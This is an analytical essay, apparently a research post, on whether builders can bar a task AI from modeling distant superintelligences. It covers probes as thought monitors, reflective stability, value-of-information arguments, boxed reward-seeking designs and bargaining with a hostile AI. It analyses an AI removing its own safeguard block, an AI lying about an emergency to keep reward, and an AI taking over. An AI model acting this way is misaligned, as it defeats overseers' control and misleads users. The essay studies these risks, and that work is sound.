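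A more powerful recognizer, such as a second language model that reads the AI's reasoning, could tell these apart. Yudkowsky's list allows questioners to be more powerful than the parts they check. That makes sense for checking whether a machine can copy itself, but less sense for distant superintelligences, because a recognizer that understood them well enough would face the same dangers as the AI. The recognizer couldn't change the AI's plans, but an extortionist might only need it not to flag anything. It could also commit mindcrime while checking the AI's reasoning for mindcrime. The builders should therefore use the simplest recognizer that works, even though it will make more mistakes.

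Those mistakes could be very common. Ramnauth and Scassellati's probes were right about 78% to 83% of the time. Suppose a probe is right 83% of the time, both when the topic is present and when it is absent, and it checks 86,400 thoughts a day, 10 of which are forbidden. It would catch about 8 forbidden thoughts and raise about 14,700 false alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 17% to about 0.01%. The 83% is an average over many layers and concepts, so builders could improve on it by choosing the best layer. They could also reduce false alarms by setting a stricter threshold, but then the probe would miss more forbidden thoughts.

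The Jacobian lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, so when a model was considering blackmail, the lens showed only "black" and "ext". Gurnee and colleagues built a second version that recognizes whole words, but someone has to choose the words in advance. Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, replicated the core findings on another company's model. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, he predicts that the lens will be useful for suggesting what to investigate but will miss important things and raise many false alarms.

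A model can also use information without representing its name. When Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage in the past tense, a probe for tense responded strongly and the model continued the passage correctly, but the word "past" stayed far down the lens's list. In another test, they told a model to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python. The word "python" rose in the lens's list, but a probe of the rest of the model's activity found almost no change. An instruction not to think about aliens might similarly clear the word from the lens and leave the rest of the activity as it was. A proxy model of a distant superintelligence could then keep running, and a search for its name would not find it.

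A recognizer that misses many thoughts might still be good enough in practice, which is the standard Yudkowsky suggested for exclusions in general. An AI probably can't work out an extortionist's demand in one step. If it needs ten steps and the recognizer has an independent 50% chance of catching each one, the AI gets through about once in a thousand attempts. But the steps belong to the same line of thought, so the chances may not be independent. If the AI represents the topic in a way the recognizer can't detect, the recognizer will miss all ten.

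## Whether a capable AI would keep the exclusion

A recognizer that interrupts forbidden thoughts is useful only while it stays in place, and a capable AI might be able to remove it. Yudkowsky's 2015 definition briefly addresses this by saying that if the exclusion is reflectively stable, the AI doesn't want to model the topic. This is the hardest part of the definition to meet. Builders can look for signs that an AI is modeling something today, but it is much harder to test what the AI will want after it has rewritten parts of itself, or when it designs its successor.

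### Tolerating a limit and preferring it

According to Arbital's *Reflective stability*, an agent is reflectively stable in some respect if, given the ability to build a successor or change its own code, it would only build a successor that thinks similarly in that respect. A stable feature needn't be a good one. For example, a paperclip maximizer is stable in caring only about paperclips, because it would only try to build other paperclip maximizers.

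An agent can approve of a feature and still build a successor that lacks it. Suppose a version of the strawberry AI accepts any plan with at least a 90% chance of success. It would accept a successor with the same relaxed standard, but it would also accept one that pushes the probability as close to 1 as it can, even by building fortresses, because that successor would also meet the 90% threshold. Arbital calls the relaxed standard reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable.

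An exclusion could disappear without the AI rebelling against it. Suppose the AI neither objects to nor values a module that screens out thoughts about aliens. When it writes a faster version of its planning software, it might drop the module because it never seems to do anything. Preventing this requires the AI to regard a successor without the exclusion as worse.

A limit is more likely to survive if the builders put it in the AI's prior. Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* notes that an agent that reasons by updating a prior wants its copies to have the same prior, or an updated version of it. This persistence is usually a problem, because the AI might never correct a flaw in its prior, such as one that lets people control it by mentioning tiny chances of enormous payoffs, whereas it would correct a mistaken belief about gravity as it learned more. Christiano agreed in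 a comment that an AI wouldn't automatically fix such flaws.

The builders of a task AI could try to use this by giving it a prior that assigns zero probability to distant minds having any bearing on the task. No evidence could raise that probability, and the AI would have no reason to give its successor a different prior. But nobody knows how to write such a belief into a neural network, and it wouldn't keep out a proxy model.

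### Why an AI would normally want to know

Knowing more usually helps an agent get what it wants, so an AI that could lift a limit on its knowledge would normally have a reason to. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent that maximizes expected utility never does worse, on average, by making a free observation before it chooses. Frank Ramsey had reached the result earlier in an unpublished note, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as another forerunner.

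The proof is short. Suppose an observation has several possible results e, each with probability P(e), and let EU(a | e) be the expected utility of act a once the agent has seen e. The two options are worth:

- **Choosing now:** max over a of Σ P(e) × EU(a | e)
- **Looking first:** Σ P(e) × (max over a of EU(a | e))

An agent that looks before choosing can pick the best act for each result, instead of one act to cover every result. If nothing better turns up, it can still pick the act it would have chosen without looking, so looking first is worth at least as much as choosing now.

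For example, suppose the strawberry AI receives an order and gives a 1% chance that the operators who sent it are impostors. Carrying out the order is worth 10 if the operators are genuine and −100 if they aren't, and stopping is worth 0. If the AI acts without checking, it gets on average

0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9.

If it can check for free and with certainty, it acts for genuine operators and stops for impostors, and gets

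0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 9.9.

A check that is often wrong may not raise the AI's average, but it can't lower it, because the AI can ignore the result. Suppose the check flags 90% of impostors but also 10% of genuine operators. Most flagged operators are genuine, so the AI does slightly better by acting even after a flag, and its average stays at 8.9. If the check flags only 5% of genuine operators, the AI should stop after a flag, and its average rises to about 9.3.

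*The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends Good's result to agents who remain uncertain about what they have observed. Thinking about distant superintelligences differs because it brings in no new evidence. But an AI that can't predict the result of a long calculation is in much the same position as one that hasn't yet read a gauge, so roughly the same reasoning should apply.

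Under the theorem, a task AI has little reason to study aliens to improve its strawberries. If a theory of alien minds has one chance in a million of raising its utility by 0.1, the expected gain is one ten-millionth, and even a tiny penalty for computing time would cancel that. The AI has a much stronger reason to find out who is giving it orders. Keeping its utilities between 0 and 1, a requirement on Yudkowsky's fictional list, would weaken that reason too, since a check against a 1% risk could then be worth at most 0.01.

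### When looking does harm

Good's proof depends on several conditions, which Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, set out:

- The observation is free of every cost the agent cares about, including time and lost opportunities.
- Looking doesn't affect anything that the success of the acts depends on, though it may change the agent's beliefs about those things.
- The agent will update its beliefs by the usual rules of probability and will go on maximizing expected utility.
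- The observation gives exactly one of several answers that exclude each other.

A distant superintelligence that predicts the AI could break the second condition. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* (2021) gives an example with two boxes and a window. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she expected you to look out of the window to see if it is raining, or $2 in the white box if she expected you not to look. The other box is empty. You think the two predictions are equally likely.

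If you don't look out the window, you take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If you look, you become confident that she expected you to, so you take the black box. As a causal reasoner, you don't believe that looking can change what is already in the boxes, so beforehand you value looking and then taking the black box at only 50 cents. So you would rather not know about the rain. A logical reasoner would also choose not to look, since it would expect about $2 for not looking and about $1 for looking. An AI has a similar reason not to think about distant minds if those minds threaten only the AIs they expect to think about them.

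In another of the article's examples, a psychologist puts $1 in the box she thinks you would choose if you had no evidence about either. If she is reliable, you get the dollar by choosing as you normally would. Then someone offers you a note that names the right box but is only 90% reliable. You will follow the note if you read it, so reading it lowers your expected winnings to 90 cents. The builders of a task AI are a little like the psychologist. They have tested how the AI behaves without the excluded topic and arranged the laboratory accordingly, and new knowledge could make their predictions wrong.

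Information can also change the person who receives it. Someone who wants to read a crime novel for the suspense should avoid a plot summary that names the villain, even if it's free and accurate, because it would spoil the book.

Ahmed and Salow describe a case in which a blurred view is worse than none. An unmarked clock has one hand, which can be in any of 60 positions, and a glance narrows these down to three neighboring ones. You can pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the position is an odd number, or 60 cents for one that returns $1 if it is even. Before looking, you would buy neither. If the hand is at 53, you learn from a glance only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so you bet on even and lose. The same happens at every position, so you know in advance that a glance will cost you 60 cents.

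This relies on the disputed idea that you can receive evidence without being able to tell exactly what it is. If that is possible, an AI with a half-finished model of an alien mind might do worse than one with no model.

Good's theorem can also fail for agents that choose by other rules. Ahmed and Salow mention people who violate the expected-utility rule because they dislike risk. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the theorem doesn't carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs, who might put the chance of something between 1% and 20% without settling on a number. An honest estimate of the chance of alien extortion would probably be a range like this.

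For a task AI, the most important danger is capture. Suppose the only way to check the operators is to work out who might be imitating them, and that this could lead the AI into a detailed model of a hostile superintelligence. If the model takes control of the AI with probability c, at a cost of 1,000, then looking is worth

9.9 − 1,000c.

The value of looking falls below 8.9 once c is above 0.1%. At 0.5%, it is 4.9, and an AI that cares about its task should prefer not to know. In this example, looking is worthwhile only if impostors are more than ten times as likely as capture.

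Many theorists wouldn't count this as an exception to Good's theorem. As Wheeler describes the traditional view, every apparent exception involves a hidden downside to learning, which the agent has to weigh against the benefit of a better decision. On this view, capture is such a downside, so the observation was never free. Either way, the AI's own goals give it a reason not to look.

### An AI that removes the block

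Lorec, a LessWrong user, argued in September 2024 that a capable AI would look anyway. The argument in *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* takes the form of a story, which goes roughly like this:

1. The builders have given the AI a limited task and made it care about leaving humanity unharmed. It has started to improve itself, is already a little smarter than they are, and thinks in ways they can't foresee.
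2. It reads *True Names*, Vernor Vinge's story about hackers hunting an opponent whose slow replies suggest that he is writing from outside the Earth. They defeat him by using all the computing power on the planet, and there turns out to be no human behind him.
3. The AI realizes that it is in a similar position. People can take each other's humanity partly on trust because they are human themselves. The AI isn't, so it has to verify what its makers are.
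4. While working on this, it notices a strange block whenever it tries to think about distant superintelligences in relation to its values.
5. The block looks like a well-meant safeguard. But aliens who have already taken control of the AI might have put it there, and might now be posing as its makers.
6. The AI feels morally obliged to rule this out, so it removes the block.

From then on, the AI alone decides how to protect itself from distant minds, and the builders' work on the exclusion is wasted. Lorec thinks it would be better to give the AI a sound defence, because the AI wouldn't need to undo that to do its job. Lorec concedes that this is only one scenario and that there are obvious objections to generalizing from it, but is more confident of the underlying idea that early superintelligences will all have to handle uncertainty about where they are and whom they are really dealing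 with.

### Whether the AI would notice, suspect and act

The story works only if the AI already has the concept of a distant superintelligence. An AI unaware of such minds would never try to think about them, so it would never run into a block. Lorec considers keeping the AI away from science fiction but rejects the idea, because a method that fails once the AI visits a library is unlikely to work on later systems.

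Even an AI without the concept might find traces of the exclusion, such as a physics textbook that skips from chapter 11 to chapter 13, or a module in its own code with no obvious purpose. It could then tell that somebody had hidden something, but not what. Lorec's AI learns much more, because its block interrupts a thought it is already having.

The story doesn't explain how the AI could suspect that aliens installed the block, since that requires thinking about aliens in relation to its values, which the block should prevent. The block must therefore be strong enough for the AI to notice but weak enough to let the suspicion through. This isn't far-fetched, because current language models are bad at suppressing a topic on request. An exclusion that stopped only detailed models of aliens would also let through a vague suspicion of them. But if the exclusion worked as thoroughly as its builders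 hoped, the AI would never suspect aliens.

The block should also raise the AI's suspicion less than the story implies, because honest makers have a good reason to install one. Suppose the AI starts with a 1 in 10,000 probability that aliens control it. It expects that such aliens would always leave a block, and that honest makers would do so half the time. Finding the block then raises the probability only to about 2 in 10,000. If honest makers would always install one, the probability stays at 1 in 10,000.

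It would also be odd for an extortionist to install the block, since its threat works only if the victim thinks about it. It might install the block after taking control, to keep rivals out, but that scenario is more complicated and less likely.

With a probability of 2 in 10,000 and the payoffs from the earlier example, removing the block is worthwhile only if the risk of capture is below about 0.002%. The AI would also have to take that risk seriously, because its whole suspicion rests on the idea that distant minds can take over AIs like itself. The more plausible it finds this idea, the more dangerous it should consider removing the block.

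Lorec's AI acts from a sense of duty to the real humanity rather than from this calculation, and an AI that felt obliged to be certain might remove the block whatever the odds. Removing it might not give the AI an answer, because aliens who could install a block could also have tampered with the reasoning it would use to investigate them. The story is a good argument against combining an exclusion with an open-ended duty to verify everything, but it is less convincing about an AI that weighs the risks or one that only wants to grow strawberries.

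### Letting the AI consider the possibility

Christiano doubted that an exclusion would last for a simpler reason, which doesn't require the AI to discover a block. In a comment on Yudkowsky's article about simulated copies, he called it "pretty futile" to try to stop a sophisticated AI from having ideas that people can have.

He was much more optimistic about straightforward remedies, such as letting the AI learn from its mistakes about simulations, and thought the disagreement came from a broader one about how sophisticated AI systems would work. He pointed out that Hutter's idealized agent AIXI weighs many predictors, including some quite simple ones that reject the simulation argument.

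Suppose the shortest of these skeptical predictors is 30 bits longer than a predictor that accepts the argument, so it starts with about a billionth of the other's weight. If the accepting predictor keeps predicting signs of a simulation, and each time gives what happens half the probability that the skeptical one does, the skeptical predictor overtakes it after 31 observations. Yudkowsky's objection still applies, since no errors would appear if the AI were in a careful simulation.

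Christiano and Lorec identify different weaknesses. If builders leave the concept out of the AI, there is no block for it to find, but it can come up with the idea by itself. If they let it have the concept and install a block, the block may hold for longer, but the AI can find it. Neither weakness would matter much if the AI could consider the idea briefly and then choose to leave it alone, just as someone avoiding spoilers can know that a novel has a villain without finding out who it is.

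### Why an AI might leave the limit alone

Lorec's story also requires the AI to be able to remove the block. The known-algorithm AI that Arbital describes, which modifies itself very weakly or not at all, might find the block and distrust it but be unable to remove it. Its builders would still have to stop it from building a tool to do the forbidden thinking, and they would have to check that any successor it designed kept the exclusion.

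An AI that could remove the block might still choose to keep it. The reader of the crime novel would leave a spoiler filter on even though she could turn it off. She doesn't need to know who the villain is to understand why she shouldn't find out. The builders could similarly explain to a task AI that detailed models of distant minds can take control of whoever builds them, without describing what any such mind would want.

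Suppose the operators estimate the risk of capture at 0.5%. The AI might worry that impostors would give it the same explanation. But it is 99% sure that its operators are genuine, so even if it assumes there is no risk if they are impostors, the average risk is 0.495%. This is nearly five times the level at which looking stops being worthwhile. The AI would keep the block and want its successor to have one too.

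This reason to keep the block might not last as the AI improves. An AI that becomes better at detecting manipulation may decide that its risk of capture has fallen to 0.05%. Looking would then be worth 9.4 and not looking 8.9, so the AI would remove the block. If it had overestimated its own resistance, it would remove the block too early and might have no chance to put it back. Lorec expects exclusions in general to be "metastable", meaning they hold until something disturbs them enough.

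It would help if the AI could get the benefit of learning an answer without having to learn it. Ahmed and Salow suggest replacing "look before you leap" with a safer rule, which is to make your action depend on the true answer to a question whenever you can do so without giving anything up. You can follow this rule without learning the answer yourself, for instance by programming a computer to place a bet that depends on what a coin is made of.

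The builders could similarly install a device that verifies the operators' identities and halts the work if they are impostors. If the device were perfectly reliable, the strawberry AI would get the full 9.9 without wondering who the impostors might be, so it would gain nothing by removing the block. A simple device could work against ordinary impostors, such as someone who has stolen a password. It couldn't detect that the whole laboratory was a simulation, because the simulators would be simulating the device too.

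## What exclusion costs and what could replace it

Even an exclusion that an AI kept willingly would make it worse at some jobs. Few jobs involve minds in other galaxies, but nearly all of them involve people. From cheapest to most expensive, the possible exclusions compare roughly as follows:

| Excluded topic | Work that would suffer | What a crude model could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Distant superintelligences | Some safety research and decision theory | Almost everything else |
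| All other civilizations | The Fermi paradox, parts of cosmology | Estimate how many there are |
| The AI's own mind | Judging and repairing its own reasoning | Keep a record of past errors |
| Game theory | Bargaining, auctions, computer security | Predict rivals from past behavior |
| Human minds | Teaching, medicine, law, translation, understanding orders | Predict when requests arrive |

### The Fermi paradox and cosmology

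The case for excluding aliens relies on the claim that no known task requires a task AI to think about distant superintelligences. Arbital adds that the exclusion shouldn't disturb the AI's other beliefs, because there are no visible aliens for those beliefs to depend on.

But seeing no aliens is also evidence. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether life starts easily from simple chemistry, and its AI thinks this is 50% likely. Suppose also that if life starts easily, there is a 90% chance that astronomers would have seen another civilization by now, and that if it doesn't, they would have seen nothing. Since they have seen nothing, the probability that life starts easily falls to 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%. An AI that couldn't think about other civilizations would stay at 50%, and it might send the laboratory looking for an easy recipe that probably doesn't exist.

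For this calculation, the AI only needs to know how common and how visible aliens would be, not what they want. Yudkowsky's definition of an exclusion allows crude models of this kind. Matolcsi (2024) uses one in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* to estimate that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away. If they were more common, he reasons, some would already have conquered the Earth.

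A task AI barred from reasoning about distant superintelligences could help with only part of the Fermi paradox. If someone asks it why we see no signs of other civilizations, one possible answer is that they destroy themselves, and another is that they hide. To compare these explanations, the AI has to consider what a civilization would be hiding from, which means modeling the minds its builders wanted it to avoid.

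Cosmology leads to distant superintelligences even faster. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) points out that if our universe is flat or open, looks much the same everywhere and has no unusual connections between its parts, then it is infinite and contains infinitely many advanced civilizations. An AI that had only measured the curvature of space would be one step from this conclusion. Knowing that such civilizations exist wouldn't tell the AI what any of them demands, though, and most astronomers never need to consider that question.

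Some questions in physics do lead to simulators. In one of Bostrom's examples, a quantum coin toss decides whether a simulator arises that would run vast numbers of simulations of people like us. On the usual view of quantum mechanics, the toss has only one result, and the probability that we are in a simulation is about 50%. On the many-worlds interpretation, both results happen in different branches, so simulated people far outnumber the others, and one might conclude that we are almost certainly simulated. An AI that couldn't think about simulators would have to skip this part of the debate. That would matter to a few philosophers of physics, but it would hardly affect a task such as producing strawberries.

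### Auctions and safety research

Game theory has more everyday uses. Suppose the strawberry AI has to buy a tank of growth medium in a sealed-bid auction against one rival. The tank is worth $80 to the AI, and the rival's past bids are spread evenly between $0 and $50. A bid of b dollars, up to 50, wins with probability b/50, so its average profit is

(80 − b) × b/50.

This is highest at b = 40, where it equals $32. The AI found its best bid from a list of numbers, without any idea of what the rival was thinking.

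If there are no past bids, the AI has to reason about the rival instead. Suppose each side knows only that the tank is worth between $0 and $100 to the other, with every value equally likely. If each expects the other to bid half of what the tank is worth to it, each does best by bidding half too, so the AI again bids $40. This time, it chose that bid by reasoning about a rival who is also reasoning about it. An AI that can do this for a rival buyer has most of what it needs to do it for a distant superintelligence. Builders who want good bids in new kinds of auction have to leave this ability in place, so they can only try to control which minds the AI applies it to.

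The claim that no known task requires thinking about distant superintelligences is weakest for safety research. Testing whether a new AI would give in to acausal extortion requires thinking about extortionists, so a task AI with the exclusion couldn't help test whether the exclusion works.

Excluding minds in general would rule out much more of this research. Arbital concedes that this exclusion would block several obvious ways to work out what people value, even for an AI that only takes orders. Many researchers also hope AI will do much of the work of making later AI safe. In the 2025 essay *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith imagines AIs helping to build a science of how other AIs behave by testing them on huge numbers of harmless inputs and seeing how each change in training alters the results.

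A behaviorist AI could do some of this by tabulating inputs and outputs without asking what goes on in between. But Carlsmith thinks the central problem is that nobody can safely test whether a powerful AI would turn down a real chance to take over. A table of its past answers has no entry for that case. To predict what that powerful AI would do, researchers need a theory of how it makes decisions, and a behaviorist AI isn't allowed to have one.

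### Work that depends on people

Excluding human minds would affect almost everything people now use AI for. For example, to translate "Maria gave Anna the keys because she was leaving" into a language that marks who "she" is, an AI has to decide which woman was leaving. The grammar allows either. It was probably Maria, because people usually hand over keys when they are going away, but if the keys were to a car, it might have been Anna. To choose correctly, the AI needs some idea of why people do things, which a table of when translation requests arrive doesn't provide.

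The same is true of teaching a child fractions or writing a contract that nobody will misread. Removing everything that reveals how people think from the training data would leave hardly any text. By contrast, in the filtering experiments on AI discussion, removing text about AI lowered small models' scores on tests of general ability by only about one point.

A behaviorist AI would still be useful for work on proteins, materials and machines. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could do one enormously important thing safely, not a general assistant, so the AI's limits matter mainly if that one thing involves people, as persuading governments to agree on something would and copying a strawberry mostly wouldn't.

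### Whether the cost is acceptable

Christiano expected people to accept such a loss of usefulness only if every reasonable approach to controlling AI had failed and either one well-coordinated group had taken over the world or the whole world had become very well coordinated. This is a strong objection to excluding human minds, since a company that did so would lose its customers to one that didn't, but a weak objection to excluding alien minds, because hardly any customers would notice.

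His other objection was that an AI that became dangerous when it started thinking about people must have a deeper fault. One possible answer comes from Arbital's example of a task AI that holds back its own power but contains a hostile mind that doesn't. The AI needn't have a hidden fault, because the danger comes from letting an unrestrained mind into a system that relies on restraint. But this answer works only for aliens, since an ordinary user isn't an unrestrained superintelligence.

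Discussing this problem could also hurt the field's reputation, so one critic on Arbital wanted stronger evidence before researchers raised such odd concerns. The person who replied largely agreed about what to say in public. They wouldn't start with this problem when talking to people who already had trouble taking AI risk seriously, and would also leave out nanotechnology, though they thought the physics behind it was straightforward. But a problem can be worth checking for in a design even if raising it is a poor way to persuade sceptics.

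### Goals that ignore hidden causes

Builders could try to give the AI goals that distant minds can't redirect, instead of restricting what it thinks about. In the keystroke example, the AI could care about the typed words rather than whoever caused them, but then it would also follow mistyped instructions as written.

They might do better with a rule about which outcomes count. Suppose the AI is 99.99% sure that it is in a simulation. Obeying the simulators is worth 1 if it is right, and obeying the programmers is worth 1 if it is wrong. It would normally obey the simulators, for an average of 0.9999 instead of 0.0001. Now suppose its goals multiply the value of anything that happens inside a simulation by r. The AI then obeys the programmers whenever

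0.0001 > 0.9999r,

which means whenever r is below about 0.0001. With r = 0, it obeys them however sure it is that they aren't real.

This rule has the same effect on the AI's choices as lowering the prior probability of being in a simulation, but the AI can still believe whatever the evidence supports. It never has to avoid a thought, so there is no block for it to discover. But the rule needs a definition of "simulation" that the AI's own concepts can match, and nobody has written one. The rule also wouldn't affect the simulators that Christiano imagined inside the universal prior, because they influence the AI's predictions directly. And since the AI may still model hostile minds in detail, one of them might escape or be conscious.

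An AI that wants high reward rather than to obey anyone has a different weakness. If it could take over the world, it could make sure nobody ever lowered its reward again.

### An AI in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed a reward-seeking agent that should have no use for power. They call it BoMAI, for "Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence". It works in separate episodes:

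1. The computer is in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads the AI's text, types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1.
2. The AI chooses its text to get as much reward as it can in the current episode, and it doesn't care about later ones.
3. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and the AI gets 0 for all the remaining steps.
4. The AI can therefore affect the outside world only after all the rewards it cares about are settled.

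A human mentor chooses the AI's actions in some episodes, and this happens more often when the AI expects to learn a lot from it. Cohen and colleagues prove that the mentor's role shrinks towards zero, and that the AI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

The reward is stored as a number in the computer's memory, which creates a loophole. The AI might consider whether it could trick the operator into starting something outside that later changes this number. It has two theories of what its reward is, the number the operator gave or the number the memory holds. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both theories fit the evidence equally well, and the AI can never distinguish between them with more evidence of the same kind.

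So the designers have to make the AI prefer the safe theory from the start. They give each model of the world limited memory during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. A model that needs ℓ cells of memory during an episode gets a starting weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = ½, a model that needs 20 more cells than another starts with about a millionth of its weight. The true state of the room fits in limited memory, and a model can update the rest of the world after the door opens. A model in which the outside world reacts to the AI during an episode has to track the room and the outside world at once, which should take more memory.

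This prior works rather like an epistemic exclusion, but it does not require naming the topic to be excluded. Simulators who read the AI's text and set its reward accordingly would be part of an outside world that reacts during the episode, so the AI should start out giving the possibility of such simulators very little weight.

The proof has serious limits. It assumes that every accurate but dangerous model needs more memory than the true one. As rough support, Cohen and colleagues report that among the better-performing agents on a public leaderboard, those in larger environments used more memory. The proof also shows only that the AI *eventually* stops using dangerous models, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches 0. In the meantime, the designers rely on an informal argument that the AI would learn early that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it could form elaborate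 plans about the outside. Nobody could run the algorithm, since it would have to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives, which would also create an enormous risk of mindcrime.

Simulated aliens came up again when Cohen (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, offered prizes for the best criticisms of an early version of the design. The largest prize, $120, went to Wei Dai for a comment about how short a program could be if it contained simulated aliens who predict accurately. Christiano won $35 for a related point about aliens who turn simple models of the world into fast ones. Cohen later replaced the prior with the one based on memory.

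Other critics questioned the AI's usefulness. Dai imagined asking it whether someone's symptoms need emergency treatment. If it says yes, the operator will leave, so it gets more reward by saying no even when the honest answer is yes. In an hour-long episode with one-minute steps, an honest answer after 10 minutes could make it lose the remaining 50 minutes of reward. Christiano objected that the AI produces answers that look good but aren't always good, and that people who relied on it would fall behind those with less restricted advisers. Cohen thought that once the AI is safe, its users can keep adjusting the setup until its answers improve.

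Researchers have also tried to get some of the benefit of short horizons in systems they can train. The podcast interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025) discusses a method that rewards each action for how good a human thinks it is, without training the AI on what happens later. Because the human looks ahead, the AI has less reason to learn schemes that succeed only after many steps. But an AI trained this way has to learn what humans approve of, which the behaviorist AI is not supposed to know.

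An AI trained for short-term reward may end up wanting more than short-term reward. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward*, from March 2026, distinguishes an AI that wants reward only in its current episode from one that wants it for every copy of the same model. The two have very similar motives, so they may be hard to tell apart in training. Even an AI of the first kind could be easy to bribe. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) warns that AIs that want things like reward are often satisfied with so little that an adversary could manipulate them, and that they "might even be susceptible to remote incentives", which wouldn't require the adversary to break into the AI company. Mallen, who works at Redwood, wrote an essay on this question in February 2026.

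### Teaching the AI to judge such arguments

Builders could also let the AI think about distant minds and try to make it reason about them well. This option would reduce the AI's usefulness the least, and it may be unavoidable for very capable systems. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, expects AIs to face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them, and wants AIs to handle them in ways that humans would endorse on reflection. One commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* similarly hoped for AIs whose philosophical competence grows with their other abilities, so that they could correct users' mistakes instead of deferring to users.

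This skill is hard to train because there is no answer key. A builder can check whether an AI has factored a number correctly, but not whether it should count simulated copies by the self-sampling or the self-indication assumption. If graders reward whichever answer sounds best, the AI learns to sound convincing. Graders could at least reward the AI for noticing when a strange argument leads to a drastic action and for asking before it acts. That requires much less philosophy, and it would stop the AI from secretly changing its goals because of an argument it had just thought of.

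Even if an AI had perfect judgement, a detailed model it built of a hostile mind could still escape. A sensible AI might therefore keep its models of such minds crude, which is close to imposing an exclusion on itself.

### Bostrom's cosmic host

All these alternatives treat distant minds as a danger, but Bostrom thinks we may owe them some respect. His "cosmic host" is whatever entity or group's preferences dominate at the largest scale, such as galactic civilizations, simulators, superintelligences or gods. He thinks a cosmic host probably exists and may support norms, much as countries support international law. If so, any superintelligence we build should become a "good cosmic citizen" that respects those norms.

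Bostrom gives moral as well as self-interested reasons. If you share a train compartment with several people who all want the window open, you may have a reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to shut it. He also thinks that minds far wiser than ours might know more about morality, if there are moral facts.

The host would influence us in much the way that worries Yudkowsky, by making what it does elsewhere depend on how it predicts we will act. Bostrom notes that humans are bad at working out what the host wants and that a superintelligence would be much better at it, so he expects the host's influence here to grow greatly if we build one. An epistemic exclusion would prevent that growth. Whether this would be good or bad depends on whether the most influential minds are more inclined to cooperate or to extort, and we have no observations of any of them.

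*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a 2026 response to Bostrom, asks whether his idea is mostly unfalsifiable. It argues that the idea depends on assumptions that need better support, about what advanced AIs want, whether aliens are rational and expand, and whether very different minds come to think alike. *Acausal normalcy* has a similar gap, since it asks what would be broadly agreeable to minds that nobody has met.

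Even if Bostrom is right, an early task AI could probably ignore the cosmic host for now. He suggests that the host may care much more about what a later, better-informed civilization does, and that short delays matter little to it unless they make us more likely never to build superintelligence. He adds that this holds only if the later civilization is inclined to follow the host's norms. Excluding the topic from an early task AI would therefore do little harm if people could still build a different kind of AI afterwards, but it might do a great deal of harm if every later AI inherited the exclusion.

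### A bargain with a hostile AI

Matolcsi sees a more practical use for an AI that thinks about simulators. Like Nelson in 2007, he hopes that a hostile AI would spare humanity if it suspected it was being tested, but his version offers a reward and avoids threats. If humanity builds safe superintelligence, it would later use a little of its wealth to simulate many societies that are about to build AI. Whenever an AI took over in one of these simulations, the simulators would give it 10 real planets if it left the humans unharmed and permanently committed itself to letting them live freely on Earth, and at most a server to run on if it didn't.

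Suppose an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible has just taken over and thinks it is in such a simulation with probability q. Sparing humanity costs it one planet if the world is real and gains it 10 if it isn't, so it should spare humanity when

10q > 1 − q,

which means when q is above 1/11, or about 9%. Matolcsi thinks the offer could also cover the cost of delay. By his estimate, waiting a year before expanding into space would cost the AI at most one part in a hundred million of everything it could reach.

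He doesn't think this defence is sure to work. The AI might not take simulations seriously, or it might think of too many possible simulators with conflicting wishes. It might also kill a great many people while taking over, because winning quickly matters more to it than a few planets.

Nate Soares, the MIRI researcher whose earlier essay Matolcsi was answering, replied that the argument depends on whether the branches of reality in which humanity survives have enough to offer the AIs in the branches where it doesn't, and not on the simulations. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of survival needn't think that it survives in 20% of branches, since the outcome may already be nearly settled without anyone knowing which way. If survival would take 75 lucky coin tosses, failed branches outnumber successful ones by 2⁷⁵ to 1, or about 4 × 10²² to 1. The survivors then couldn't secure even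 one star for the humans in failed branches by trading everything they own.

Matolcsi answered that the branches needn't have split recently. Soares agreed that 75 coin tosses could change a great deal over 50 years, because they affect who is born. But he argued that survivors from such distant branches would have many more doomed populations to rescue, and that other AIs would be bidding for the same resources. If anyone traded for us, he thought it would more likely be kind aliens, who might buy copies of our brain states.

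The two disagree about who would reward the AI for sparing humanity, but in either case the AI has to think about minds it has never met. An AI with a thorough exclusion would therefore never consider the offer. Suppose that without the exclusion, an AI has a 10% chance of taking over and would spare humanity half the time, which leaves a 5% chance that everyone dies. If the exclusion removed every reason for mercy, it would have to bring the chance of a takeover below 5% to make humanity safer. If Soares is right that the survivors can offer almost nothing, the exclusion would remove much less mercy, and even a small reduction in the risk of a takeover would make up for the loss.
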